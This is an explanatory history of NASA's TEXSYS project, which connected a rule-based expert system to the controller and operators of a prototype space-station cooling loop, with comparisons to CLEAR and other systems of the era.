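# Joining Rule-Based Expert Systems to Conventional Controllers and Human Operators, from the 1980s to Today

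## What was a rule-based expert system doing in a control system?

An expert system is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying rules, taken from human specialists, to stored facts. An early example, MYCIN, came out of Stanford University in the mid-1970s. A physician answered its questions about a patient, and the program returned a likely cause of the infection and a recommended drug treatment. In *Expert Systems*, a survey of what the technique could offer a space station, Buchanan reports that MYCIN's conclusions were as good as those of Stanford's infectious disease specialists.

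In the 1980s engineers began to attach programs of this kind to running equipment, where ordinary control software already read the sensors and worked the valves. The expert system was added on top of that software to do part of an engineer's job: notice abnormal behavior, find the cause and choose a remedy. This was a big change from medical consultation, and most working expert systems still waited for a person to type in the facts. Buchanan listed the monitoring of fast-changing devices among the problems that needed more research. As late as 1990 Ali, in *Intelligent systems in aerospace*, found that most knowledge-based systems for diagnosing faults could not work in real time, meaning fast enough to keep up with the equipment.

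### Rules, facts and an inference engine

A rule is an if-then statement, such as "if the flow is low and the pump is running normally, then something is restricting the flow". The fact base holds the program's current information about the equipment, including recent sensor readings. The inference engine is general-purpose code that matches rules against facts and adds each new conclusion to the fact base, where it can satisfy the conditions of other rules.

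Buchanan treats the separation of specialized knowledge from general reasoning as the main principle of the design. An engineer who learns more about valves can then change the rules about them without changing the inference engine. Buchanan concedes that the principle is easier to state than to follow.

Many of the rules are heuristics, rules of thumb that give a plausible answer quickly without guaranteeing a correct one. This matters a good deal in a control system because an expert system can run exactly as its programmers intended and still reach a wrong diagnosis if the specialist's rule of thumb does not fit the case. A correctly written program for sorting a list or solving an equation does not have this problem.

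Three rules are enough to show how the reasoning proceeds. Suppose that a pump sends coolant to several heat exchangers, each with its own isolation valve:

1. If the pump is running normally and the total coolant flow is low, then something is restricting the flow.
2. If something is restricting the flow and one heat exchanger is hotter than its heat load explains, then the coolant line to that exchanger is blocked.
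3. If the coolant line to an exchanger is blocked, then close and reopen its isolation valve and check the flow again.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The readings show a normal pump, a low flow and one hot exchanger. Rule 1 infers a restriction, rule 2 infers a blocked line from the restriction and the high temperature, and rule 3 yields an action. Backward chaining starts from a question or a goal, such as finding out whether the line is blocked. The inference engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, which requires a restriction and a hot exchanger. It then looks for a rule that concludes there is a restriction and finds rule 1. Together, the two rules require the pump, flow and temperature readings. Forward chaining suits a stream of incoming data, while backward chaining saves work when someone has already posed the question.

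NASA's Thermal Expert System (TEXSYS), which engineers connected to a full-size prototype cooling system in 1989, used both forward and backward chaining. The early prototypes matched readings to faults by forward chaining, according to *Thermal Expert System (TEXSYS) Final Report* (Glass, 1992). To carry out a procedure, the program set a goal and used backward chaining to find the tasks that would achieve it.

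### What the controller left to a person

A conventional controller is numerical software that reads sensors and holds a quantity at a setpoint, the value an operator has chosen, by adjusting a valve or motor whenever the reading drifts. It also runs fixed sequences, such as opening valves in order at startup, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit.

The thermal engineers who tested cooling equipment for NASA had controllers of this sort. According to *NASA Systems Autonomy Demonstration Project*, a paper Dominick, Bull and Healey wrote shortly before the 1989 demonstration, the controller handled startup, temperature changes and shutdown, and notified the operator when a reading passed its limit. The operator then had to analyze the situation and decide how best to respond.

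In the example of the blocked line, the controller would report a high temperature at one exchanger. A failing pump, too much heat entering the loop or a faulty sensor could cause the same alarm, and each needs a different response. Telling the causes apart means comparing several readings and knowing how the equipment behaves. The expert system was meant to add this ability. Dominick and colleagues argued that TEXSYS would control routine operations as before and also analyze the data, act to recover from a fault and explain its diagnosis to the operator.

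Glass describes a real fault during the tests for which an alarm limit alone would have given the operator only the symptom. A valve stuck shut, total flow dropped, and TEXSYS notified the operator at once. When the temperature downstream rose beyond the range expected for the current heat load, the program reported a possible blockage and cycled the isolation valve. Normal flow returned, which showed that the valve had been stuck.

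Fixed limits can also act too late. During ground tests, engineers protected the space shuttle's main engine with automatic cutoff limits, voting among redundant sensors, and human monitors, and they recorded 300 to 500 measurements in a typical test. Ali still counts 27 major incidents since 1975, against more than 1,200 successful firings. Rocketdyne, the engine's builder, wrote an improved detection algorithm and tried it on data from five tests. In some cases it detected the problem before the existing limit would have stopped the engine. Five tests are few, and the algorithm used only slowly sampled data, so the result shows that fixed limits could be improved on, but not that an expert system was the way to do it.

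Each rule links known symptoms to a known fault, so a set of rules covers only the faults somebody thought of beforehand. Ali calls much of this reasoning shallow, and adds that large sets of rules respond slowly and interact in ways that make it hard to add or remove one. Model-based reasoning starts from a description of the components and their connections. The program works out what the sensors should read if every part is working, compares this with the actual readings, and looks for a component or sensor whose failure would explain any mismatch. It can therefore find a fault that nobody wrote a rule for, though the search takes time and depends on a decent model. TEXSYS combined the two methods. Its rules, which referred to a model of the components, handled most known faults, and it used the slower search for mismatches mainly to find bad sensors and unforeseen failures. Glass doubts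 that models alone could have replaced the rules even on much faster computers, because some components behaved in strongly nonlinear ways that the engineers could describe only by rules of thumb.

### Why NASA and Congress wanted it

In the 1980s, people monitored telemetry, the continuous stream of sensor readings that spacecraft send down. One person can follow only so many readings, so a large system needed many people. Glass gives this expense as a reason to automate. He also says that people dislike waiting for rare anomalies, do it badly, get tired and have to leave the console. He offers no measurements for this second reason and presents it as common knowledge among engineers.

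A permanently inhabited space station would increase the expense because it would need constant monitoring. NASA's *Systems Autonomy Technology* (1987), a program plan covering about ten years, warned that without enough automation, astronauts would spend their time on housekeeping instead of research and ground staffs would grow. It expected automation to reduce staff, free crew time and save missions by replanning quickly when something went wrong. These were hopes more than findings, and the plan described the knowledge-based systems then in use as generally small, slow, unconnected to other systems and "fragile", meaning that they began to fail rapidly at the limits of their knowledge.

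Congress also wanted advanced automation to spread through American industry, with the space station as the visible demonstration. NASA set up an Advanced Technology Advisory Committee in 1984 in response to a congressional mandate. Public Law 98-371 required the committee to report on automation and robotics for the station, and then to report on NASA's progress twice a year. The seventh of these reports, NASA's *Advancing Automation and Robotics Technology for the Space Station Freedom* (1988), shows that Congress never budgeted for the larger automation program the committee had also recommended.

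The Systems Autonomy Demonstration Project grew out of this interest. It began in 1986 as a joint effort of two NASA centers, Ames Research Center in California, which did research on artificial intelligence, and Johnson Space Center in Houston, which operated spacecraft. Ames built the expert system, TEXSYS, and its operator interface. Johnson supplied the cooling equipment, the engineers who understood it, the control software, and the data link between that software and TEXSYS.

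The aim was to build a knowledge-based system that could control a complex piece of space equipment in real time. The system was also meant to perform fault detection, isolation and recovery, which means noticing abnormal behavior, finding its cause and returning the equipment to a working or safe state. According to Glass, the software had to run the cooling system's normal operations, diagnose all its major failure modes and correct at least a few failures in real time.

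The original plan of 1986 also listed five broad objectives: in-house staff and tools, a focus for NASA's automation research, a way to validate automation before handing it over to users, credibility for automation inside NASA, and credibility for NASA's own experts among outside researchers. The project was therefore meant to persuade as well as to test, which is a reason for caution when its own engineers report on its success. Dominick and colleagues admit that the team chose the particular equipment fairly late, after building software tools with some capabilities that the equipment did not need.

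NASA planned the cooling demonstration as the first in a series. The series was to progress from control of one subsystem in 1988 to joint control of cooling and electrical power in 1990, a hierarchy of expert systems in 1993 and a distributed network of them in 1996. The first demonstration was delayed by a year, to August 1989. NASA budgeted about $65 million for the whole technology program for fiscal years 1988 to 1992, including about $2.4 million for the cooling demonstration.

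### The cooling loop

The equipment was a prototype of the external cooling system for Space Station Freedom, which NASA was then designing. Engineers called it a thermal bus because it collected heat from many places and carried it to radiators. The system was two-phase, meaning that its ammonia coolant changed from liquid to vapor and back as it circulated.

Liquid ammonia entered the evaporators, where it absorbed heat from equipment and boiled. The vapor passed to the condensers, gave up its heat to the radiators and became liquid again. A rotating pump that could work without gravity kept the fluid moving. An accumulator, a reservoir of liquid and vapor, took up changes in volume. A back-pressure regulating valve set the loop's temperature by controlling the pressure, which determines the boiling point of ammonia. Operators could choose a setpoint between 35 and 70 degrees Fahrenheit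 (about 2 to 21 degrees Celsius).

Glass lists 86 temperature sensors, 22 sensors for pressure or pressure difference and 8 flowmeters on the loop, as well as sensors on the pump, the accumulator and the regulating valve. Another 30 values were calculated. A commercial control package collected the data and provided manual and limited automatic controls. The programmers had a smaller loop of similar design at Ames to practice on.

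Two properties made the loop a reasonable choice. Its temperatures and pressures changed slowly, which gave a slow program enough time to run; Dominick and colleagues recommend choosing such equipment for that reason. It was also so nonlinear that nobody had produced a workable numerical simulation of its changing behavior, so there was a case for trying rules and approximate models. The usual argument for expert systems, that they preserve and spread scarce expertise, was weaker here because the hardware was new and most of the specific expertise did not yet exist when work on TEXSYS began. Johnson's engineers first had to run the loop and document how it behaved, how to operate it and what its known faults looked like before Ames could turn those documents into the operational rules.

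### What "autonomous" meant

The project's sponsors expected less independence than its name implied. NASA's 1987 plan defined an "autonomous" system as one with no person in its control loops, and a "semiautonomous" system as one in which automation had only partly replaced the person. A subsystem that sent reports to the crew but took no instructions counted as autonomous, as did a crewed space station while nobody was sending messages to it. The planners thought complete autonomy might be possible for simple, well-defined subsystems, but unattainable for complex ones and in most cases undesirable. They foresaw supervisory control, in which people made the high-level decisions and could step in at lower levels while the computer did the rest.

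The advisory committee complained in 1988 that "autonomy", "expert system" and related terms meant different things to different people at NASA, and NASA recorded this as a cause of poor coordination between its offices. The expert system TEXSYS had an advisory mode, in which it proposed an action for the operator to confirm or veto, and an autonomous mode, in which it acted without waiting for confirmation. Even then, its powers depended on the fault. Dominick and colleagues expected to inject ten component failures in the demonstration. TEXSYS was to take control of the recovery in four of them, including a blocked evaporator and a failed pump motor, and only give advice in the other six, including a slow leak.

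The engineers therefore had to connect a slow program that reasoned in symbols to the fast numerical software already running the equipment. They also had to decide what the operator, who remained responsible for that equipment, should see, approve and be able to stop.

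## Why was it hard to connect an expert system to a running controller?

A conventional controller repeats the same short calculations at fixed intervals, so an engineer can calculate in advance how long each pass will take. An expert system's workload depends on what the readings show. Each conclusion can trigger more rules, and the search for an unfamiliar fault can branch many times before it ends. The program may finish in a second while the equipment runs normally but need minutes when several things go wrong together, which is when the operator most wants an answer.

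Control engineers call a system "real-time" only if it responds to a defined class of events within a guaranteed time. Builders of expert systems often used the word to mean only "fast". Hamilton (1990), in *An Architecture for Real-Time Qualitative Reasoning*, objected that earlier researchers working on model-based programs had concentrated on speed and done little about predictability, which Hamilton thought mattered more. The objection is sound, because if a diagnosis usually takes ten seconds but occasionally takes five minutes, an operator watching a temperature climb cannot tell whether to wait for it.

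In each update cycle, TEXSYS took in new data, reasoned about them, and reported or acted. Glass gives the limit for a cycle as one minute, which is long by the standards of control engineering. The team still struggled to meet it, only partly because the computers were slow.

### Different machines and languages

*Integration of Symbolic and Algorithmic Hardware and Software* (Gregg, Healey and colleagues) concludes that running the controller, the expert system and the operator's displays on one computer would be too slow. The controller was built on a commercial package called FLEXCON and ran on MicroVAX minicomputers, and its programmers worked in FORTRAN. The expert system, TEXSYS, ran on a Symbolics workstation built specially for Lisp, the language most artificial intelligence researchers then used. A separate general-purpose workstation drew the displays.

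The controller and the expert system also described the equipment in different terms. In the controller's database, a flowmeter was an entry with a current value, an update interval and some limits. In TEXSYS, it was part of a model of connected pipes, valves and heat exchangers, and the rules mostly used states such as "low" or "very low". NASA therefore needed another program, the TEXSYS Data Acquisition System (TDAS), to translate between the two. *TDAS The Thermal Expert System (TEXSYS) Data Acquisition System* (Hack and Healey, 1987) describes a plan to run TDAS on the controller's own computer and do as much of the numerical work there as possible.

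An earlier expert system gave the project a reason to divide the work this way. TQMSTUNE, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tuned a triple quadrupole mass spectrometer, a chemical analysis instrument. The expert system ran on a Lisp workstation, while an ordinary minicomputer operated the instrument. One routine, the "tweaker", adjusted a single setting until the signal reached its maximum. The programmers first wrote this routine in Lisp on the workstation, then rewrote it in FORTRAN and moved it to the minicomputer. Tuning then took one-sixth as long.

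Gregg and colleagues concluded that a symbolic program performs better with high-level information than with large amounts of raw data. However, the programmers had changed the language and the location of the adjustments at the same time, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from FORTRAN and how much from keeping the adjustments close to the instrument. This hardly mattered for TEXSYS, since the team could use FORTRAN and keep the adjustments there too.

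Different NASA centers built the two halves of the system, and each was still changing its own software. Dominick and colleagues report that the groups agreed on a list of subroutines, or self-contained pieces of code, through which TEXSYS would communicate with the conventional software. Programmers at Ames could then reorganize the rules, and programmers at Johnson could rewrite the code behind a subroutine, without having to understand each other's programs. Dominick and colleagues credit the list with keeping integration problems to a minimum. They were members of the project writing before its final demonstration, but agreeing on such a list is ordinary good practice in software engineering, and there is little reason to doubt that it helped.

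### How a rule obtained a reading

In the version that Gregg and colleagues designed for the small cooling loop at Ames, the person writing a rule did not have to think about the network. For example, a rule might test whether the pressure before the condenser was above some limit. When the inference engine tried to look up the pressure, a small Lisp routine automatically fetched the current value from the controller's computer for the rule to compare with the limit. The commercial toolkit in which the team built TEXSYS called this mechanism an active value.

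The routine could fetch the value by sending a request over Ethernet, the network that joined all three computers, or by using a dedicated link that gave the Lisp machine direct access to part of the MicroVAX's memory. The controller's computer copied the latest readings into that shared memory, so TEXSYS could read them without most of the overhead of the network software. Gregg and colleagues kept Ethernet for commands and for messages to the operator's displays. They said TEXSYS could have worked without the dedicated link, but more slowly.

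### Too many readings to reason about

TEXSYS could get the readings easily, but it might not have had time to process them all. Hack and Healey listed the sensors they expected the Johnson loop to have and the interval between readings for each type. Multiplying out their figures gives the number of readings that would arrive every ten seconds.

| Sensor | Number | Seconds between readings | Readings in ten seconds |
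|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 72 | 10 | 72 |
| Flow | 8 | 1 | 80 |
| Pressure | 20 | 5 | 40 |
| Liquid level | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Pump speed (analog) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pump speed (digital) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 104 | | 214 |

The network could easily carry the readings. Each was 32 bits, so the raw values came to less than 700 bits a second on a network rated at 10 million. The reasoning was more demanding, because any reading that reached TEXSYS could set off a chain of deductions. When the loop was running steadily, most of the 214 readings would add nothing new.

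TDAS therefore had to decide which readings were worth sending. In the 1987 plan, it would first smooth each reading to remove electrical noise. Operators already did this mentally by following the average of a fluctuating value. TDAS would then calculate how fast the value was rising or falling and compare the smoothed value with the alarm limits. If the value was outside the normal range, TDAS would also check whether that kind of sensor could validly report it. It would put any violations on an agenda, which it could sort by importance, and send the agenda to TEXSYS. If it found nothing worth reporting, it would send an empty message, which also confirmed that the connection was still working.

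A fixed filter would have worked poorly for diagnosis, because a reading that is unimportant in normal operation can distinguish between two explanations of a fault. Hack and Healey give the example of an evaporator that is absorbing nearly as much heat as it can and may boil dry. Its surface temperature starts to rise and its inlet valves stay open almost all the time. TDAS would report both changes, and TEXSYS would then request every reading from that evaporator, significant or not, until it had dealt with the problem. TEXSYS could also change the limits that TDAS applied.

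The version the team used in 1989 relied heavily on deadbands, which are ranges within which a sensor reading can change without being reported. With a deadband of one degree, for instance, a temperature that wavers between 60.2 and 60.7 produces no report, but a jump to 62 does. A narrow deadband lets a lot of noise through to the expert system, while a wide one can hide the start of a fault. There was no formula for the right width. Glass reports in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Software Tools for Distributed Intelligent Control Systems* (Herget, 1990) that the team refined the deadbands and alarm limits by trial and error during testing.

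Deadbands alone could also miss slow faults, because a small leak might change a reading too little between scans to look significant. TDAS fitted two trends to each analog reading, one to the last five values (25 seconds) and one to the last sixty (five minutes). The trends had their own deadbands and alarm limits. Glass considered these trends necessary for telling the faults apart.

### From the flowmeter to the screen

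The stuck valve that reduced the coolant flow in the 1989 tests shows how the parts worked together. The reading from the main flowmeter took this route:

1. The controller sampled the flowmeter, along with every other sensor, once every five seconds and stored the value in its database.
2. TDAS scanned the database after the update, calculated the trends and compared the new flow with the previous one.
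3. Because the drop was larger than the deadband, TDAS marked the reading as significant. It would send such a reading when TEXSYS next requested data, or at once if the reading had crossed an alarm limit.
4. TEXSYS entered the new flow in its model of the loop. It marked the conclusions it had drawn from the old value as no longer believed, carried the new value along the modeled connections and translated it into a state, in this case an abnormally low flow.
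5. The rules compared the abnormal states with the known faults. Low total flow was a fault of the system as a whole, and several different component failures could cause it.
6. TEXSYS passed a message to the operator's interface, which had one screen for the expert system's diagnoses, instructions and explanations and another for the state of the cooling loop.

The rising temperature downstream then had to follow the same route before TEXSYS could suggest a blockage.

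Each stage added delay. Suppose the flow changes just after the controller has sampled it, and TEXSYS has just begun a 20-second cycle. Up to five seconds pass before the next sample. If TEXSYS requests data only once per cycle, the reading can then go unused for most of 20 seconds, and reaching a conclusion may take 20 seconds more. The operator would learn of the change about 45 seconds after it happened, even though nothing had malfunctioned. The cooling loop could tolerate this delay because it changed slowly.

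### Facts that went out of date

The equipment kept changing while TEXSYS reasoned about it. In the earlier example of the blocked coolant line, the first rule concludes from the low flow and the normally running pump that something is restricting the flow. The pump may begin to fail a few seconds later, before the second rule has used that conclusion. The program may then diagnose a blocked line from a new temperature reading and a pump reading that was correct when taken but is now out of date.

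With active values, each rule fetched a reading when it needed one, so two rules in the same chain of reasoning could use different values for the same pressure. Gregg and colleagues described an alternative in which the expert system explicitly requested its data and so controlled when its fact base changed. The facts would then be consistent with one another, but they would grow older as the program worked on them, so they were useful only if the cycle was short.

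TEXSYS also had to withdraw conclusions when the readings behind them changed. It used a truth maintenance system, which recorded which conclusions depended on which readings. When the flow reading changed, TEXSYS used this record to find everything it had deduced from the old reading and mark it as disbelieved. Without the record, the fact base could still list a blockage long after the valve had reopened.

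The remedy gradually slowed the program, because the truth maintenance system marked old conclusions as untrue but did not delete them. Small variations in a reading produced new chains of facts, and the discarded ones accumulated in memory. Glass's paper in Herget reports that the team had to take TEXSYS out of service every four to five hours and spend about twenty minutes clearing the record. A program meant for constant monitoring was therefore unavailable roughly 7 percent of the time.

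### Alarms that arrived during reasoning

In the 1988 design for the Ames loop, the controller's computer could only reply to requests from the expert system, TEXSYS, and the operator's interface. Active values made this arrangement necessary. If a sensor reading went outside its limits, the computer had to wait for the next request from TEXSYS before it could attach a warning to its reply. TEXSYS could then request details.

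If TEXSYS was busy with a long chain of deductions that required no new readings, a warning had to wait until its next request for data. Gregg and colleagues accepted this risk because they expected TEXSYS to request data constantly, and expected the wait to be very short compared with the time it needed to deal with the alarm. That was a reasonable assumption for a fast program working with slow equipment, but much less so when nobody could predict how long the program would spend reasoning.

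The same paper sketched a message router on the controller's computer. The router would deliver commands and warnings immediately but hold routine information until a program requested it, so that only urgent messages would interrupt the expert system. Small monitoring programs would watch the data and issue a warning if, for example, a pressure rose too fast.

By the 1989 demonstration, TDAS worked in a similar way. It sent alarm violations at once and held other significant readings until TEXSYS requested them. An alarm could therefore reach TEXSYS within seconds, but the change did not speed up TEXSYS's reasoning, which could take another half a minute to explain the alarm.

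For this reason, the loop's basic protection stayed outside the expert system. Glass describes four layers of control. The conventional layer at the bottom responded in milliseconds, and its built-in limits would shut the equipment down if the equipment approached an unsafe state. Above that layer, software carried out fixed procedures and filtered the data. The expert system came next and responded in seconds, and the operator at the top might take seconds or minutes. A late diagnosis could waste time or lose a chance to recover, but it did not disable the automatic shutdown.

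### From three hours to ten seconds

Dominick and colleagues wrote in 1989 that choosing slow-changing equipment and powerful dedicated computers had eliminated most timing problems, though the network software required some careful work. But according to Glass's account of the development, when the team first connected TEXSYS to the small Ames loop in July 1988, one update cycle took about three hours, even though the program had received only four new readings.

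At the Johnson controller's five-second interval, the readings would have changed 2,160 times in the three hours TEXSYS needed to process the first set. Its diagnosis of the loop would have been three hours out of date. Filtering could not have helped much, because four readings was already very little data.

The early program was slow because it interpreted its rules, which it used both to diagnose faults and to carry values from one component to the next. Each time the program used a rule, the inference engine had to read it as a general statement and search for matching facts. John Nienart, one of the programmers, wrote a compiler that did this general work once, in advance, instead of in every cycle. It turned each rule into a small Lisp function and attached the function to the relevant place in the model, so a new flow reading could start the functions attached to that flow.

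A comparable cycle then took about ten seconds, roughly 1,000 times faster than before. Glass elsewhere says that the compiled rules ran roughly 3,000 times faster than the interpreted ones. Both figures can be right. If running the rules had taken the whole three hours, compiling them would have cut that to less than four seconds, and the rest of the ten seconds may have gone to work that the compiler did not speed up, such as truth maintenance and communication. Glass says that real-time control would have been impossible without the improvement.

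Even at ten seconds, TEXSYS took twice as long as the controller, which refreshed its readings every five seconds. TEXSYS could not process every update, so it depended on TDAS to pass on the important ones.

### Startup

During startup of the Johnson loop, temperatures, pressures and flows all changed at once, so a large share of the readings crossed their deadbands and the cycle lengthened to between 30 and 45 seconds. Some of the valve operations during startup needed a faster response than TEXSYS gave even at its normal speed.

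The team first widened the deadbands greatly for every sensor that was not critical to startup. TDAS then sent almost nothing from those sensors, and TEXSYS could keep up with the rest of the data. But this meant that TEXSYS received the least information about much of the loop during startup, one of the periods when the loop changed most. The alarm limits were separate from the deadbands, but Hack and Healey had planned to relax some of them during startup too, because readings that were normal then would be abnormal in steady operation and would cause false alarms.

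The second remedy was to take the urgent valve operations out of the main cycle. The programmers wrote them as small independent control loops that could check a condition, work a valve and check again without waiting for the rest of the program to finish reasoning. The operator could not rewrite the loops while they ran, but the loops could branch, repeat and look up facts in the model, which gave them a limited range of prepared responses to changing conditions.

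TEXSYS used the same method for some recoveries. Gas that did not condense could build up in the ammonia and make the pump less effective. The slow part of the program only had to diagnose this problem and start a recovery loop, which then checked the pressure difference across the pump at each update. If the difference was very low, the loop opened and closed a valve to release some gas. If it was only somewhat low, the loop left the valve alone for that cycle. The loop stopped once the difference returned to normal.

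The gain came from separating a simple, repetitive task from an open-ended one, not from a change of computer, since these loops ran on the same Lisp machine as the rest of TEXSYS. Tests on the small loop at Ames had helped the team find where this separation was necessary, and Glass says the team also solved most of the timing problems in startup and shutdown there.

### Why TEXSYS could not follow rival explanations for long

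Some faults produced symptoms that were hard to tell apart. An engineer can keep two or three explanations in mind until new readings rule some out, and the Ames team considered having TEXSYS do the same. The program could create a separate "world" for each explanation, containing a complete and consistent set of beliefs about the loop, and keep all the worlds until only one matched the readings.

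Every world required its own deductions from the new data. In tests, the time for an update rose linearly with the number of worlds, and Glass's 1990 workshop paper blames an inefficient method of indexing the possible faults. The normal cycle took about 20 seconds with a single world. If the time was proportional to the number of worlds, *n*, then

cycle time = 20 × *n* seconds,

and the one-minute limit allowed only three. A fourth would have taken the cycle to 80 seconds. If some of the 20 seconds was a fixed cost that did not grow with the number of worlds, a few more might have fitted, but Glass gives no breakdown.

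One ambiguous symptom with three possible causes would use all three worlds, and two independent symptoms with two possible causes each would need four, one for every combination. The program might also have to keep the worlds for several cycles while it waited for later evidence. During that time, a fault in the equipment would keep the program running at or beyond its limit.

The team could have replaced the commercial software for handling worlds with a more efficient version of its own. But it was late in the project, so the programmers chose to rely less on the method. They wrote more of their knowledge about faults into explicit rules, which produced the mix of rules and model described earlier.

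TEXSYS still had to distinguish between known faults with similar symptoms. To do this, it could look at how the loop had reached its present state instead of waiting to see what the loop did next. Suppose two faults both end with a low flow and a high temperature, but the flow falls first in one and the temperature rises first in the other. A record of the recent past is enough to tell them apart immediately. TEXSYS stored the last five states, with their times, for about 10 percent of the quantities in its model. Glass reports that this was enough to distinguish all the known faults and added very little to the cycle.

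The compromise gave up some of the generality that made model-based reasoning attractive. Rules also could not help with unforeseen faults, so the system could still be slow to handle them. In the live tests, conflicts between sensors could still stretch a cycle to several minutes. TEXSYS was fast enough in most cases, but it had no guaranteed response time, so it was not strictly a real-time system.

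### Two narrower connections

Other teams avoided much of this trouble by limiting how much the expert system interacted with the control software. In *Getting Expert Systems Off the Ground*, Stephan and Erikson of TRW, an aerospace company, describe how a model-based diagnostic system built with a tool called MARPLE was attached to prototype flight hardware. The diagnostic program ran on a separate computer and had only limited interaction with the software that controlled the hardware. The experiment mainly tested whether model-based reasoning could isolate failures in real equipment, and it succeeded.

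The limited connection kept the test simple, but the test therefore provided little evidence of whether the expert system could have worked closely with the controller. Stephan and Erikson recognized this, and in *Getting expert systems off the ground* they call for engineers to develop the expert system and the control software together, with the hardware developers involved from the beginning. They also recommend deciding which diagnostic tasks belong in the expert system and which ordinary procedural software would handle better. The programmers of TQMSTUNE and the TEXSYS startup loops had arrived at much the same division, partly by discovering that their first versions were too slow.

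NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was stricter about time. Hughes's *CLEAR* describes an expert system for the control room of the Cosmic Background Explorer, a satellite for studying the origins of the universe. The satellite would communicate with the ground through a relay satellite in four or five 20-minute sessions a day. In each session, analysts had to follow more than 100 measurements of the two spacecraft and the link between them. CLEAR would watch the same data, identify faults in the link and advise the analysts how to correct them.

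New data arrived every 3 to 5 seconds, and the designers required CLEAR to convert each batch of text into its own format, check the values and draw its conclusions before the next batch arrived. A 20-minute session would contain 240 to 400 batches. If data did not arrive on time, the program was to warn the analyst, because an expert system that keeps reasoning from old readings can give the impression that all is well.

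The designers met the deadline largely by letting some tasks take longer, namely recording events, responding to the analyst and displaying explanations. The explanations were fixed texts, and Hughes says that CLEAR did no backward chaining to produce them, because the program had to keep monitoring the data. Unlike TEXSYS, CLEAR did not try to maintain several hypothetical versions of the equipment.

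CLEAR also moved away from specialized computers, while TEXSYS still depended on its Lisp machine when the project ended. The CLEAR team built its first prototype on a Lisp machine with an elaborate development toolkit, then redesigned the whole system in C using CLIPS, a simpler tool for rule-based programs from NASA's Johnson Space Center. The new version ran on the personal computers already in the control room. Hughes calls the performance of CLIPS "respectable" but gives no measured times. Because he wrote before the satellite's launch, he describes what the designers required but not how reliably the program met those requirements in service.

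Hughes says that developers concentrate on collecting and organizing the specialist's knowledge, and often grossly underestimate the work of connecting the program to its data source and its users. They may also wait until the last phase to test with real data, trusting that the data will match the written specification. Real data are often incomplete or inaccurate, and small departures from the specification can cause serious trouble at that stage. He recommends building a data simulator if the real source is not available.

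CLEAR also had the advantage over TEXSYS of being passive. It sent no commands, so a late or mistaken conclusion might mislead an analyst but could not by itself change anything on the spacecraft.

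## Who gave the commands: expert system, controller or operator?

CLEAR could not move any equipment, so its users never had to ask who had just closed a valve. On the Johnson cooling loop, a valve could be closed by the operator, by the conventional controller running one of its fixed routines, or by TEXSYS. The operator relied on an understanding of what the equipment was doing, the controller on a database, and TEXSYS on a model. A command from any one of the three could make the information used by the other two wrong.

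This is especially troublesome for a program that diagnoses faults, because a command it does not know about looks like a failure. To simulate a failed pump motor, an engineer on the test team switched off the pump at a manual panel. The pump's speed, power and flow dropped to zero while the computers still listed it as commanded on, and TEXSYS reported a motor failure, as the team intended. The evidence would have been the same if an operator had stopped the pump for a good reason.

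Glass records such a case from August 28, 1989, the first day of the formal demonstration. The loop overheated and TEXSYS requested an emergency shutdown, but the operator vetoed it. When the pump began to draw too much power, the staff shut the loop down by hand, and TEXSYS then reported that the pump motor had failed.

The operator and TEXSYS came into more direct conflict during startup. The pump took about 45 seconds to come up to speed. The written procedure called for two valves to open at 2,000 revolutions per minute if the flow to the pump's bearings was high enough, and for a third to open at 2,800. If the bearing flow then fell below 0.3 gallons a minute, one valve had to close again. An operator might close a valve because the flow was low, and TEXSYS would open it again. At other times TEXSYS received a low flow reading after the loop had already recovered, and closed a valve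 unnecessarily. Glass blames the time lag between the operator's readings and those that reached TEXSYS. Because of this lag, both could follow the procedure correctly and still work against each other.

The controller could also interfere. On August 15 someone ran one of its setup routines while the loop was running. The routine switched off the pump, which ended the startup.

### One commander at a time

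Gregg and colleagues had foreseen conflicting commands in their 1988 design for the small loop at Ames. Two programs needed to be able to work valves, switch pumps, and change setpoints and alarm limits: TEXSYS and the operator's interface, HITEX (Human Interface to the Thermal Expert System). The controller's computer could have accepted commands from both at once. The designers decided that it should accept them from only one:

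1. In normal operation, TEXSYS is the only program that sends commands to the controller.
2. An operator who wants to open a valve asks for this through HITEX, which passes the request to TEXSYS.
3. TEXSYS issues the command, so it knows about the change when the next readings arrive.
4. If TEXSYS crashes, the controller's computer notices the lack of activity and lets HITEX send commands directly.

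The version at Johnson kept this route. An operator could click on a valve in a diagram of the loop or choose a procedure from a list, such as startup, shutdown or a single venting of gas. The command went from HITEX to TEXSYS, then to the data link TDAS, and then to the controller.

The arrangement protects the model well because, if TEXSYS has issued every command, it does not have to infer whether a valve is closed because of a fault or was closed deliberately. Gregg and colleagues also thought the expert system was the best place to resolve conflicts between commands, but they did not explain how it should choose when the operator's request contradicted its own plan.

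The drawback was that the operator had to reach the equipment through the least proven program in the system. The programmers were still correcting TEXSYS during the tests, and a rebuild on the evening of August 17 scrambled its model. On August 2 an operator tried to change a valve from the expert system's screen, and the task got stuck in a loop while handling the confirmation. On August 10 a message between TEXSYS and HITEX took two minutes to arrive. The links between the computers often failed several times a day during the first weeks of testing but were more reliable in the demonstration week.

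The fallback in step 4 covered only some of these problems. A computer can easily detect that a program has gone silent, but a program that is very slow or has a wrong model may keep sending messages. On August 11 a single TEXSYS cycle took 346 seconds. The person running TEXSYS took it offline, and the staff shut the loop down from the controller. An automatic handover might have done the same, depending on how long a silence was needed to trigger it, but Gregg and colleagues don't say how long that was.

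Returning control to TEXSYS was also a problem. A person could take over quickly, but the expert system could not simply resume where it had stopped. Earlier on August 11, a refrigerant leak had set off the gas alarms and the staff had shut down the loop. They restarted it from the controller while they reset TEXSYS. Afterwards they twice simulated a failure of the back-pressure regulating valve, and TEXSYS missed it both times. Judging by the test log, the reason may be that TEXSYS had not carried out the startup, so its model lacked a value it needed to judge the valve's position. The programmers changed the code.

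### Two ways to keep the model informed

An expert system can keep track of commands that an operator issues. *Advanced Fault Management for the Space Station External Active Thermal Control System*, by Morris, Hill and Robertson (1992), describes a later program for the same kind of cooling system, built with G2, a commercial tool for real-time expert systems. When an operator opened or closed a valve through its interface, the change went to the hardware and also altered the program's numerical model.

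A model that records commands can still be wrong about the equipment. On July 26, 1989, TEXSYS closed the wrong valve on the Johnson loop and could not reopen it because the valves' power supply was set to 12 volts instead of 24. The valve stayed shut for about ten minutes while the controller's screen showed it as open. The program needs readings that confirm what the valve did, whichever party gave the command.

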